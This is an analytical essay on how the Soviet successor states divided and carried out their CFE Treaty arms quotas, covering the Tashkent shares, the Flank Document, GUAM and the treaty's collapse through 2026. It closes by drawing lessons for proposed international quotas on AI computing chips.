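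Wallner points out that counting the fleet's disputed equipment also put both countries above their ceilings. Ukraine was technically over by more than 700 items, and it also exceeded its limit of 100 land-based naval aircraft by 84. Russia's excesses in several measures ranged from 230 to 299. ACDA notes that Ukraine's excess was smaller than the amount in dispute, so Ukraine would have been within its limits if the disputed units had gone to Russia.

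The two prime ministers settled the fleet's division and basing on 28 May 1997. The 20-year agreements let Russia keep up to 25,000 naval personnel in Ukraine. Only 2,000 of them could be marines or land-based air crews, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Naval Force Levels in Ukraine Codified*, which left little room for a Russian coastal division. Ukraine's parliament ratified the agreements only in March 1999, by 250 votes to 63 (the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Parliament Ratifies Black Sea Fleet Agreements*).

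Russia and Ukraine divided the fleet's assets in November 1997, which finally made clear which tanks belonged to each country. By mid-1998 Russia had carried out more than half of the shared naval reductions, and American officials expected the two countries to finish the rest. But Ukraine had still not completed its part in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department. The breach was mostly a matter of principle, because both countries' naval forces were "well below" their limits in 1998.

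### What Russia, Ukraine and Belarus destroyed

The eight successor states still destroyed or converted more than 18,300 items in the treaty area by the deadline, according to ACDA. That was about 93 percent of the 19,689 items the Soviet Union would have had to cut, not counting the naval items. However, some of their cuts were in aircraft and helicopters rather than the missing tanks and armoured vehicles.

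Official totals for each country are harder to find, but scattered figures allow an estimate:

| State | Items to eliminate | Eliminated by November 1995 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Russia | about 10,500 | about 10,500 |
| Ukraine | 5,222 | 5,222 |
| Belarus | 3,758 | about 2,810 |
| Total | about 19,480 | about 18,530 |

The Russian figure comes from Nichol, who reports that Russia had eliminated 7,464 items, or 71 percent of its excess, by December 1994. Wallner confirms that Russia met all its obligations by the deadline except the naval ones. Ukraine had to destroy 2,450 tanks, 2,222 armoured vehicles and 550 aircraft, and it also met all but its naval obligations. The estimate for Belarus is its liability minus the 945 items by which it still exceeded its limits. The sum for the three states is close enough to the American total to suggest that they made almost all the reductions.

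Wallner counts 47,424 items eliminated across all 30 members, or 95 percent of what the treaty required. ACDA puts the total at more than 50,000. Members also carried out over 2,300 inspections in this period, and most of the information they checked proved accurate.

The cost of destroying equipment was a constant complaint. Within a month of the treaty's first application, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for armaments said that destroying a tank cost over 7,000 rubles and an armoured personnel carrier over 4,000. In December 1992, Germany, Russia and Belarus joined Ukraine in asking for cheaper methods. In April 1993, at a base outside St Petersburg, Russian warrant officers showed foreign observers that they could put a tank out of action by disabling one side of its drive system instead of both and by cutting only partway through the turret ring and gun barrel. The Joint Consultative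 Group accepted the new procedures. In June it also approved a German compactor, nicknamed the "cheese slicer", for crushing lightly armoured vehicles.

This was not enough for Belarus, which had about 10 million people, a collapsing economy and the armour of a Soviet front-line district. It estimated that its reductions would cost $33 million, or roughly $8,800 per item, and asked the United States to pay. Washington held back at first because it did not want to end up paying for all the successor states, but in March 1994 it offered Belarus and Ukraine $5 million each. Belarus met its target for that year.

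On 23 February 1995 President Alexander Lukashenko suspended the reductions, calling their cost "economically unjust". He also cited NATO's plans to enlarge, according to Nichol. His deputy foreign minister soon said that work could resume if Belarus received money, and Belarus indicated that it would rather sell its surplus tanks than scrap them. A joint protest from NATO's members had no effect. Belarus resumed reductions only in the autumn, after a visit from the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, and some technical aid. By then it could no longer meet the November deadline.

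On 17 November all 30 members, including Belarus, issued a statement identifying the states that were not in compliance. Ten days later Belarus presented a plan to finish by 26 April 1996, but it missed that date too. Based on Belarus's cost estimate, destroying the remaining 945 items would have taken about $8 million, which was a small sum for the Western governments that wanted them destroyed.

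Russia fell much further behind east of the Urals, where it had taken over the Soviet political pledge to eliminate 14,500 items by the end of 1995. About 9,000 remained, and some of the equipment was now in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Six weeks before the deadline, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko asked the Joint Consultative Group for more time and said the equipment was no threat because weather and neglect had ruined it.

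In May 1996 the other members agreed to extend the deadline to 2000 and, in effect, accepted his argument about the weather. Russia could leave tanks and armoured vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, then invite foreign experts to examine a sample before it scrapped them. If it could not find enough tanks to destroy, it could destroy extra armoured vehicles in place of up to 2,300 of them and eliminate the tanks later, when it had the money.

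## Attempts to change the shares and the end of the treaty system, 1993 to 2026

By the November 1995 deadline, Russia had brought its total holdings within its Tashkent shares, apart from the disputed naval equipment, but it still had too many ground weapons in the flank zone. It had argued since early 1993 that the zone's ceiling was too low. The Soviet Union had accepted that ceiling when the whole Caucasus lay inside its borders. Russia's new southern border ran through the region, and by 1995 Russia was also at war in Chechnya, inside the zone. In June 1993 the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, said the limits had to change. According to FAS, his general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured combat vehicles and 820 artillery pieces from the limits. Ukraine complained too, mainly about the cost. NATO's members did not accept all of Russia's claims, but in its report in the U.S.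 Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), the State Department conceded that the new borders and Russia's low limit for armoured combat vehicles raised legitimate questions.

In autumn 1995 NATO offered to redraw the zone. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It* described the offer as effectively legitimising the status quo. All 30 members adopted the resulting Flank Document in Vienna on 31 May 1996. It removed Russia's Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions, part of its Rostov region, and Ukraine's Odessa region from the zone. Russia's Tashkent flank limits would now apply to a smaller area, and a new, looser limit would cover the original area.

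| Russian ground equipment, active and stored | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tashkent limit for the flank zone | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Limit for the same area from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Increase | 500 | 2,320 | 720 |
| Grachev's demand in 1993 | 400 | 2,420 | 820 |

Moving a line on the map gave Russia increases totalling 3,540 items, almost all of the 3,640 that Grachev had demanded. Its national share stayed at 6,400 tanks, and no neighbour lost any quota. Under the document, Russia could also get more room in a second way, which did involve its neighbours' shares.

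### The reallocation clause

Section IV, paragraph 3 of the Flank Document, which the States Parties to the CFE Treaty adopted, gives Russia the right "to utilize, to the maximum extent possible, reallocation" of the "current quotas" for tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery set at Tashkent, "in accordance with existing agreements". Such reallocations must be made "by means of free negotiations and with full respect for the sovereignty" of the states involved.

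On a close reading, the clause gave Russia nothing new. Any successor state could already ask another for part of its share, and the "existing agreements" included the Tashkent protocol, which required every interested party to consent to an increase. The clause left out aircraft and helicopters, which the flank ceiling did not cover.

Russia wanted the clause because the Soviet successor states had already divided up their full allowance for active equipment in the zone. Under the original rules, Russia could gain only what another state there gave up.

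Even if Ukraine, Moldova and the three Caucasus states had handed over their entire active flank allowances, Russia would still have needed the new map. Together, those allowances came to 1,220 armoured combat vehicles, about half of what Grachev wanted.

The clause's wording worried the neighbours. It named only Russia and described a right to be used "to the maximum extent possible", so a government that turned Russia down might seem to be obstructing something all 30 members had agreed. They worried more about paragraph 2 of the same section, which used nearly the same words about Russia's right to deploy equipment temporarily, including on other members' territory.

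Russian forces already in neighbouring countries counted against Russia's limits, not the host's. The new Russian limit applied to the flank zone "as understood by the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" when it signed the treaty, which included Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and southern Ukraine. A Russian tank at a base in Armenia therefore counted towards the same limit of 1,800 tanks as one near St Petersburg, and not towards Armenia's limit of 220.

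The counting rule was fair to the hosts, but someone could read its wording as permission for Russia to keep its 1,800 tanks anywhere in the old Soviet zone, including Crimea.

### How the neighbours answered

Russia began talks with Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine in 1996, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither the conference documents nor the later US Senate debate gives a figure for the quotas Russia wanted from any of them. Several of these neighbours set out their own positions in statements they attached to the Flank Document on the day they adopted it. The texts are in Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997).

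Azerbaijan got the strongest protection, a complete exemption. The conference chairman declared that the members would not use temporary deployment or reallocation "in the context of the Azerbaijan Republic". Azerbaijan also had no quota to spare, since it was over its own limits.

Ukraine set four conditions. The new Russian limit would give Russia no rights in Crimea or in the Nikolayev, Zaporozhye and Kherson regions. Russia could not use the document to keep Black Sea Fleet equipment in Ukraine once the two countries had divided it and agreed dates for its removal. Ukraine would keep its right to deploy equipment temporarily in the new flank area. The reallocation clause would "in no way affect" Ukraine's rights under the Tashkent Agreement, so Russia would still need Ukraine's consent. Russia replied that the Ukrainian statement would not impede the document, and each side kept its own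 interpretation.

Moldova's statement concerned troops, not quotas. Its constitution makes the country neutral and bans foreign forces, so Moldova could not accept even a temporary deployment. It also pressed for the 1994 agreement on Russian withdrawal to come into force.

Georgia was in a weaker position and worded its response more carefully. In September 1995 it had signed a treaty giving Russia long-term use of bases at Vaziani, Akhalkalaki and Batumi, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Implications of Russian-Georgian Basing Deal* (1995) reports. Georgia did not refuse to discuss its quotas, but it said it had "very serious concerns" and insisted that any deployment or reallocation be freely negotiated and respect its constitution.

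Armenia attached no statement. Although it was Russia's ally and hosted Russian forces, there is no sign that it gave up any of its share. Doing so would have broken its parity with Azerbaijan. Russian weapons were secretly going to Armenia in these years, which suggests that its government wanted more tanks than its quota allowed.

Turkey, part of which lay in NATO's flank zone, added that neither paragraph could weaken the treaty's rule on host-state consent. Russia warned that if it did not get the benefit of the agreed "flexibilities" by 31 May 1999, it reserved the right to use others that the negotiators had discussed but left out.

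No successor state is known to have transferred any of its quota under the clause. The three Caucasus states still had identical ceilings in the revised treaty of 1999, which makes a lasting transfer from any one of them very unlikely. A temporary or informal arrangement would not show up in those ceilings, so it is harder to rule out.

### The American offer and the Senate's conditions

All 30 members had to approve the Flank Document before it could enter into force, so each of Russia's neighbours could block the new map. The map mattered far more to Russia than a few dozen tanks of extra quota. The first deadline for approval was December 1996, which the members later extended to 15 May 1997.

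The United States wanted the document approved, and during the negotiations American diplomats had given Russia a classified note. On 29 April 1997, Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis described part of the note to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, saying that the United States was "prepared to facilitate or act as an intermediary for a successful outcome" in talks between Russia and the new states. Senator Richard Lugar said in the Congressional Record (1997) that these talks covered both temporary deployments and changes to the Tashkent quotas.

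For Russia, a successful outcome would have been an agreement. Davis said the purpose was to reassure the smaller countries and make sure that any agreement was voluntary, and other officials spoke of levelling the playing field. Some Republican senators suspected that Washington had promised to put pressure on Georgia or Moldova, and the committee's report said it was "alarmed" by parts of the American negotiating record. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, shared the suspicion. The administration was also trying to get Russia to tolerate NATO's enlargement, and he asked officials, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?"

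The committee attached 14 conditions to its approval, and the first three dealt with pressure on Russia's neighbours. Their text is in the Congressional Record for 9 May.

The first condition restated that the United States wanted Russian forces out of any former Soviet state that had not agreed to their presence. The second required all 16 NATO members to issue a joint statement before the president could complete ratification. In it, they had to affirm that the document gave nobody a right to station or deploy equipment without the host's freely expressed consent, that every state could still use its full entitlement, and that reallocation needed the consent of all the states concerned. NATO's members issued the statement in Vienna on 8 May.

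The third condition required American diplomats, when acting as intermediaries, to ensure that Moldova, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Georgia kept the right to reject, or accept with conditions, any request for their Tashkent quotas. The condition did not mention Armenia. The committee's only provision about that country required a report on whether it had let weapons through to the separatists in Azerbaijan. The full Senate widened the report to cover other countries in the Caucasus.

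Democratic senator Robert Byrd wondered why anyone needed a condition to stop the United States from helping Russia intimidate its neighbours. "It would seem to me that would be a given," he said in the 14 May debate (Congressional Record). Biden agreed that the condition was unnecessary and thought it somewhat demeaning, but accepted it because it committed the administration to its own account of the note. The Senate approved the document unanimously that day.

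President Clinton welcomed the vote but objected to seven of the conditions, including the second and third. In a message released by The White House (1997), he wrote that the Senate was claiming to direct powers that belonged to the president alone. This made the third condition a doubtful guarantee in American law, though its political effect was more definite. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CFE Treaty*, the Moldovan foreign ministry told its parliament that the Senate's conditions met the country's concerns, and the parliament ratified the document on the last day.

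The other three also waited until the final days. Georgia's parliament ratified on 13 May but refused to count the weapons of Abkhaz and South Ossetian separatists against its quota. The Ukrainian president, Leonid Kuchma, issued a decree the same day, and his deputy foreign minister admitted to a "big change in our position", made partly to satisfy the United States. Clinton urged the Azerbaijani president, Heydar Aliyev, in a letter to approve the document, and on 15 May officials in Baku were still saying that the decision was up to Aliyev. Azerbaijan must have consented at the last moment, because the document entered into force that day.

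### GUAM

Opposition to the Flank Document brought Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova together. In 1996 their deputy foreign ministers met in Vienna at the suggestion of Azerbaijan's Araz Azimov, because they thought the West was conceding too much to Russia in the treaty talks. Diplomats in Vienna soon called the four "GUAM", after their initials. In *The Organization for Democracy and Development GUAM*, the Georgian diplomat Japaridze calls the 1996 meeting the first brick in the group's foundation. The four presidents made the group official in a joint communiqué in Strasbourg on 10 October 1997.

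Pavliuk also traces the alignment to the flank dispute in *GUUAM* (the group's name after Uzbekistan joined in 1999), but he dates its start to late 1996 and early 1997. The difference is probably one of emphasis. Tolstov (2008) writes in *The GUAM Phenomenon* that the four countries' diplomats were consulting each other at the United Nations and elsewhere as early as 1995.

The four also had common interests outside the treaty. All wanted closer ties with the West and had reason to distrust Russia, and several hoped to profit from a route for Caspian oil that avoided Russian territory. RFE/RL gives oil and mistrust of Russia as the main motives for Georgia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, and the flank revisions as part of the reason Moldova joined. But the treaty talks gave the four something specific to coordinate on, in a body where each had a veto.

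Ukraine insisted that its charter with NATO, signed in July 1997, should allow foreign troops in a country only with that country's consent or by a decision of the UN Security Council.

### Did the consent rule protect the smaller states?

The rule protected the quotas of Russia's neighbours. Russia had a written right to seek reallocation, large forces nearby and an American offer to help with the talks, but there is no record of a neighbour giving up a tank from its quota. Without the rule, the members might have settled the flank dispute by giving Russia part of the southern states' shares, which would have been simpler than redrawing a map.

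The rule did not stop Russia from gaining relative to Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia. Under the Tashkent limits, Russia could have about twice as many armoured combat vehicles in the flank zone as the three combined. From 1999 it could have more than five times as many in the same area, while their quotas stayed at 220 each. They had to approve this change too, but this time 26 other governments wanted them to agree, and Pavliuk writes that the four gave in under strong Western pressure.

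The rule also did not cover territory. Moldova kept its full quota of 210 tanks, but a Russian garrison remained there even though Moldova had asked it to leave. Requiring consent did little for Georgia, whose government was too weak to refuse. Georgia had formally consented to Russian troops, but Pavliuk describes that consent as forced on it in 1993, when ethnic conflicts threatened to break up the country.

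The rule also worked better because other states backed it. The chairman's exemption for Azerbaijan, NATO's joint statement and the Senate's conditions all repeated a right that the Tashkent protocol had already given these countries. The states backing it evidently did not think the protocol was enough by itself.

### The shares in the 1999 revision

The treaty's members agreed on a full revision, the Agreement on Adaptation, in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It would have abolished the two groups of states and given each country a national ceiling in all five categories. A separate territorial ceiling would have limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on each country's land, whoever owned them.

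Territorial ceilings would have closed part of the gap in the Tashkent rules. If a country had a territorial ceiling of 220 tanks and 150 tanks of its own, foreign forces could have kept at most 70 there, apart from temporary deployments. A Russian tank based there would have counted against both Russia's national ceiling and the host's territorial ceiling.

Most of the Tashkent numbers would have carried over as national ceilings. The main exception was that Kazakhstan's tank limit would have risen from zero to 50, while Russia's would have fallen from 6,400 to 6,350.

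Two days before the signing, Russia had also promised to cut its equipment in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000 (*Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia*, 1999). The original treaty let a state temporarily deploy up to these numbers in any one country in the flank zone, so Russia could treat the remaining equipment as a temporary deployment. Russia met the target in December 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian CFE-Limited Arms Leave Georgia*.

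The revision never entered into force, so the Tashkent shares of 1992 remained the legal limits. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members would not do so until Russia had carried out its Istanbul pledges to withdraw from Moldova and close its bases in Georgia. The Jamestown Foundation's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference* reports that the GUAM states and NATO together blocked a Russian attempt to advance ratification at a review conference in 2006. Tractatenblad's *Consolidated text of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2001) prints the treaty as it would have read after the revision.

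The GUAM states held out for the withdrawal of Russian troops, which helped to delay the territorial ceilings that would have limited those troops. They had reason to accept the delay, since they would have lost their best means of pressure by ratifying first.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and blamed NATO's failure to ratify the revision. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that Russia also stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group in 2015. Russia remained a party to the treaty and the Tashkent Agreement after both steps, so its formal limit was still 6,400 tanks.

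Other members waited several years before they responded in kind. In November 2011, three years after its war with Russia, Georgia announced that it would no longer send Russia data or accept Russian inspections, though it would keep to the treaty with everyone else (Caucasian Knot).

Russia left the treaty for good in 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It denounced the treaty in a law of 29 May, notified the other members on 9 June, and withdrew at midnight on 7 November, after the required 150 days (Joint Forces News, 2023). The Russian foreign ministry declared the treaty "history for Russia once and for all" (quoted in Khan, 2023, *Russia's Formal Withdrawal from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

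The same day, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty because they would not keep complying while Russia did not (Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023)). By July 2024, all 22 NATO members in the treaty had sent notices to the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary (Dutch Treaty Database).

Bulgaria's suspension took effect at once, France's a month later and Germany's after five months. Belgium invoked a fundamental change of circumstances, the doctrine that American officials had considered in 1991 in case Ukraine refused to accept the treaty's limits. Germany argued that its obligations had become largely one-sided without Russia. France said it had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn so that the treaty could resume one day. It also suspended the 1996 Flank Document.

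### Where the eight successors stand

Five of the eight successor states have withdrawn from the treaty, suspended it or sent some other notice about it. The table draws on the Dutch Treaty Database.

| State | Tashkent tank share | Position under the treaty |
|---|---:|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | Withdrew on 7 November 2023 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | Party, no suspension listed |
| Belarus | 1,800 | Suspended, by a notice of 12 June 2024 |
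| Armenia | 220 | Party, no suspension listed |
| Azerbaijan | 220 | Party, no suspension listed |
| Georgia | 220 | Suspended, by a notice of 22 November 2023 |
| Moldova | 210 | Suspended, by a notice of 4 June 2024 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | Party, probably suspended since December 2025 |

In October 2023 Belarus suspended the treaty only towards Poland and the Czech Republic and promised to keep fulfilling it towards the other parties. Poland objected. Eight months later, when most of NATO's suspensions were already in effect, Belarus suspended the whole treaty.

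Moldova's government approved the suspension of the CFE Treaty in March 2024, and parliament approved it in April. Interfax's *Moldovan govt approves withdrawal from CFE Treaty* (2024) called it a withdrawal, but the text that parliament passed keeps the option of returning, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Following Poland* (2024). In its notice, printed in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Traité sur les forces armées conventionnelles en Europe* (2024), Moldova cited a fundamental change of circumstances, as Belgium had.

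Kazakhstan's position is less certain. The depositary circulated a communication from Kazakhstan on 8 December 2025, but the title does not indicate the content. It was probably a notice of suspension, because nearly every notice since Russia's withdrawal has been one.

The Tashkent Agreement is still formally in force. Under Article 12 of the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty*, it lasts as long as the treaty, which still has 29 parties. Under Article 8, a state that withdraws from the treaty automatically leaves the agreement, so Russia left both on 7 November 2023. Seven states remain in the agreement.

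The Tashkent Agreement has no rule for suspension of the CFE Treaty. The states that have suspended the treaty are presumably still parties to the agreement, but their shares have no practical effect while the treaty is suspended. If the treaty resumed, the old shares would apply again, except Russia's.

There is also no rule for reassigning the share of a state that leaves, so Russia's quota of 6,400 tanks has not passed to anyone. Another successor state could in theory ask for part of it, with the consent of the other interested parties, but would have little reason to because hardly any state still applies the limits.

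If Kazakhstan has suspended the treaty, only Ukraine, Armenia and Azerbaijan are still bound to apply it, and only towards one another. Their shares total 4,520 tanks, about a third of the Soviet quota. Russia, which invaded Ukraine, has no limit, but Ukraine is still formally limited to 4,080 tanks.

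## What the division suggests for quotas on AI computing power

Some researchers want governments to limit the chips that train and run advanced AI, much as the CFE Treaty limited tanks. A compute quota caps the AI computing power that a country or company may own or use. If a quota holder broke up, somebody would have to divide its quota, as the Soviet successors did at Tashkent. Few proposals set such quotas, and the most detailed draft treaty has no rule for a member that breaks up.

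### What the proposals would cap

Most draft agreements limit how developers train AI, but not how many chips a country may have. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals generally set a threshold for the computing power used in training and regulate any AI above it. An early example is Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Two include caps on chip production, but the paper's list of measures does not include national shares.

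The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit of computing power) would have to be in a monitored facility. A council, at first only the United States and China, could limit the world's annual chip production, but the draft doesn't divide that production among countries or companies.

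A training limit does not have to be divided when a country breaks up, because it applies to each training run, whoever carries it out. But the draft has no clause on whether a member's successor states would be bound. Its only provision of this kind is for withdrawal, with 12 months' notice.

Some of the draft's other numbers would also change if a member split. It allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year on each member's territory, so if one country became three, they could face 60 in total. The CFE Treaty had a similar problem with the vehicles it exempted for internal security forces, because eight states could each claim an allowance meant for one.

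The United States came closest to putting national quotas into force. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on advanced chips in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The bureau set allocations of processing power for individual countries. These covered exports from 2025 to 2027, according to the tracking service PolicyRisk. An allocation capped what American officials would license for a country but did not entitle it to any chips. If a country with an allocation had split, Washington could have published new figures for the successor states without asking anyone. It rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying.

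National caps also appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. Countries agree to limit growth in their production of computing power to fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies would then buy permits under each country's cap at the auctions described in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), and could trade them freely. A reviewer, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, expects the balance between countries to be the hardest part to negotiate and sees no obvious number for them to settle on, a problem the delegations at Tashkent also had.

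*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving quotas directly to companies. Each would get a yearly allowance of computing operations for running AI products and could sell or save what it did not use. Operations used for training would not count against the allowance.

Hardly anyone in this field has looked at the CFE Treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions it for its inspections, which resembled those in nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article of their draft, including the 1922 naval treaty, but not the CFE Treaty. The comparisons with Tashkent below are therefore inferences from the 1992 record, and nobody who drafted these proposals has endorsed them.

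### One million chips and three countries

Suppose a quota allows a federation 1,000,000 chips of one standard type, and it has exactly that many. The federation breaks up into three countries: West, Centre and East. West has few people but cheap electricity, so most of the data centres are there. Centre has most of the people and the head offices of the companies that own the chips. East is the poorest.

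West wants to divide the quota by location, which would let it keep every chip on its soil. Centre proposes a formula like Russia's "generalized indicator", averaging each country's share of population, economic output and electricity supply. After some months they agree on a split between the two proposals, slightly closer to Centre's because Centre's companies own the chips.

| Country | Population | Output | Electricity | Quota by location | Quota by formula | Quota by bargain |
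|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| West | 20% | 25% | 45% | 600,000 | 300,000 | 430,000 |
| Centre | 55% | 60% | 35% | 300,000 | 500,000 | 420,000 |
| East | 25% | 15% | 20% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |

West now has 170,000 chips too many, while Centre could add 120,000 and East 50,000.

The example can also include a regional limit, like the ceiling on the CFE flank zone. Under this limit, the old federation had promised to keep no more than 180,000 chips in its eastern border region, which inspectors find hard to reach. Such a limit is plausible, since Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours. The region covers all of East, which has 100,000 chips, and a strip of Centre with another 80,000, so it is already at its limit.

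East loses because it has a quota of 150,000 chips but can install the last 50,000 at home only if Centre moves 50,000 out of the strip. Centre could move them to its land elsewhere without giving up any quota, but it has little reason to pay for the move. If Centre refuses, East stays at 100,000, a third below the quota it negotiated. The formula would have given East 200,000, which would exceed the regional limit even if Centre's strip were empty. West has no land in the region and loses nothing. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova were in East's position in 1992.

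But people can use chips from a distance, whereas Georgia could not have defended itself with tanks parked near Moscow. East could leave 50,000 of its chips in West's data centres and run them over a network, and Centre could do the same with 120,000. No chip would have to move, the border region would stay at 180,000, and all three countries could use their full quotas. However, East would give up control of its chips in West, because West could switch them off.

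### Chips on another country's land

The three countries would still have to agree on whose quota those 170,000 chips count towards. A chip might be owned by a company in Centre, located in West and used by customers in East. If each country said the chip counted towards another's quota, it would not be counted under any of them.

The Baltic settlement suggests that a quota agreement should name, in writing, one party responsible for each item it limits. Moscow agreed to count its tanks in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania against its own quota, although those countries were outside the treaty. A compute agreement could likewise count each chip against the quota of its owner's country, wherever the chip is located.

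That would be harder to apply to chips than to tanks. The Soviet army owned its tanks, guarded them and decided where they went. Companies own most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. If a company with 100,000 chips moved its head office from Centre to West, an owner-based rule would shift those chips from one quota to the other, even if the chips themselves stayed where they were.

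Counting chips against the quota of the country where they are located would avoid that. Scher and colleagues put the main duties on the country with jurisdiction over the site, and let owners keep their chips and use them remotely. For banned research, they consider a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and they hold each country responsible for its part. This works for a ban because all three governments can forbid the same research, but under a quota it would count the same chips three times.

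But counting by location would bring back the problem in the example. West would be 170,000 over its quota, and East could not use its last 50,000. Counting by owner suits the division better, as long as the agreement fixes each company's nationality at the start and requires consent to change it.

The host of a data centre also has more control over it than the Baltic governments had over the Soviet forces on their territory. Those governments could turn inspectors away but could not disable a Soviet tank regiment, whereas a host can cut off a data centre's electricity. If East relied on chips in West, it would want a treaty right to keep them running as well as a right to count them.

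### A fixed total and inherited duties

The most useful part of the 1992 settlement for a compute quota is probably the rule that the successors' shares had to add up to the old Soviet quota. Without such a rule, West, Centre and East could each claim the federation's full 1,000,000 chips after a breakup, tripling the total allowed.

Duties to get rid of equipment need the same treatment. The Soviet successors had only a joint minimum, and the reductions they declared fell short of it, whereas the Czechs and Slovaks wrote down a number for each country. If the federation had owned 1,200,000 chips at the start and had to destroy 200,000, West, Centre and East could also write down a number for each. Dividing the duty by where the chips were located would give them 120,000, 60,000 and 20,000 to destroy, respectively.

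Two rules in Scher and colleagues' draft would make missing equipment easier to trace. Members would list the chips in every large cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Under a similar rule for tanks, the unusable ones that Russia and Armenia both refused to count would have stayed on one country's list.

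A list can't be more accurate than the first count it is based on. In Epoch AI's figures, 4.5 million chips, about 22 percent, have no identified corporate owner. Compulsory declarations under a treaty would account for many of them. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect only sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so East could hide several thousand chips in an ordinary building.

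The comparison with tanks is weakest for the fixed total, because the supply of chips can grow quickly. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow by nearly half in five months, about as long as the Tashkent bargaining took, and about 21-fold in the 40 months that the CFE Treaty allowed for reductions. An effective cap would hold its members below this rate, but a holder could gain a lot by stalling or by staying outside it.

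A fixed number would also go out of date. If the federation's quota equalled three months of world sales when it signed, at the same assumed rate it would equal 40 percent of three months' sales a year later and 16 percent after two years. A count of chips would also become a poor measure of computing power, because each new chip does more work. The CFE Treaty could treat an old tank and a new one as equal for decades, but a compute quota would have to be set in a unit of computing power, such as the H100-equivalent, with new chips converted into it as they came out.

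On the other hand, growth could make the bargaining easier. The Soviet successors were dividing a total that could not rise, so one country's gain was another's loss. If the three invented countries agreed on percentages of a rising total, those below their share could reach it by adding new chips rather than taking existing ones from another country. Once the total had risen by 40 percent, West's 43 percent would be 602,000 chips, so it could keep all of its original 600,000.

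AI chips last only a few years, so the deadlines for destroying surplus chips would have to be months rather than the years the CFE Treaty gave its members. A successor that delayed for four years would use its surplus chips while they were worth most, then mostly scrap chips it was about to replace anyway. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for moving large clusters into declared facilities.

### Consent or a market

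The Tashkent rule on consent for increases would stop Centre from pressing East into handing over 50,000 chips' worth of quota in a private deal, because West could object.

*AI 2040* and *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by contrast, would let holders sell their quotas. A market helps when needs change quickly. There is no record of a Soviet successor giving Russia any of its quota, but this did little harm because hardly any of the successors could afford more tanks. A computing quota that nobody could transfer might leave data centres idle in one country while companies in another were short of capacity.

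The drawback is that the richest buyer could end up with nearly everything. Centre's companies could buy all of East's permits, perhaps from East's companies and against the wishes of East's government. East might also choose to sell one year and regret it when the same permits cost ten times as much.

The two rules could be combined, so that companies trade permits freely within their country's share, but moving part of the share to another country requires the consent of all three governments. Scher and colleagues make a somewhat similar distinction. Members could normally sell each other AI chips after a check, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of the whole council, because a factory adds to a country's computing power for many years.

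If companies could save unused computing allowances, their quotas would be harder to divide than the tank quotas were. If Ukraine kept 1,000 fewer tanks than its quota allowed one year, it could not keep 1,000 extra the next. A company that saved its computing allowances could build up a large reserve, and if it split, it would have to divide this reserve as well as its yearly share.

### Who would have to accept a division

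All the CFE Treaty's members accepted the Tashkent shares at Oslo, so other governments knew which state had to keep to each quota. A rival of the invented federation would want the same assurance, above all that the three new quotas still added up to 1,000,000.

Scher and colleagues' draft would need far fewer signatures. Amendments take effect once the council, at first the United States and China, agrees. Approval could be quick, but a small country bordering a state that broke up would have no vote.

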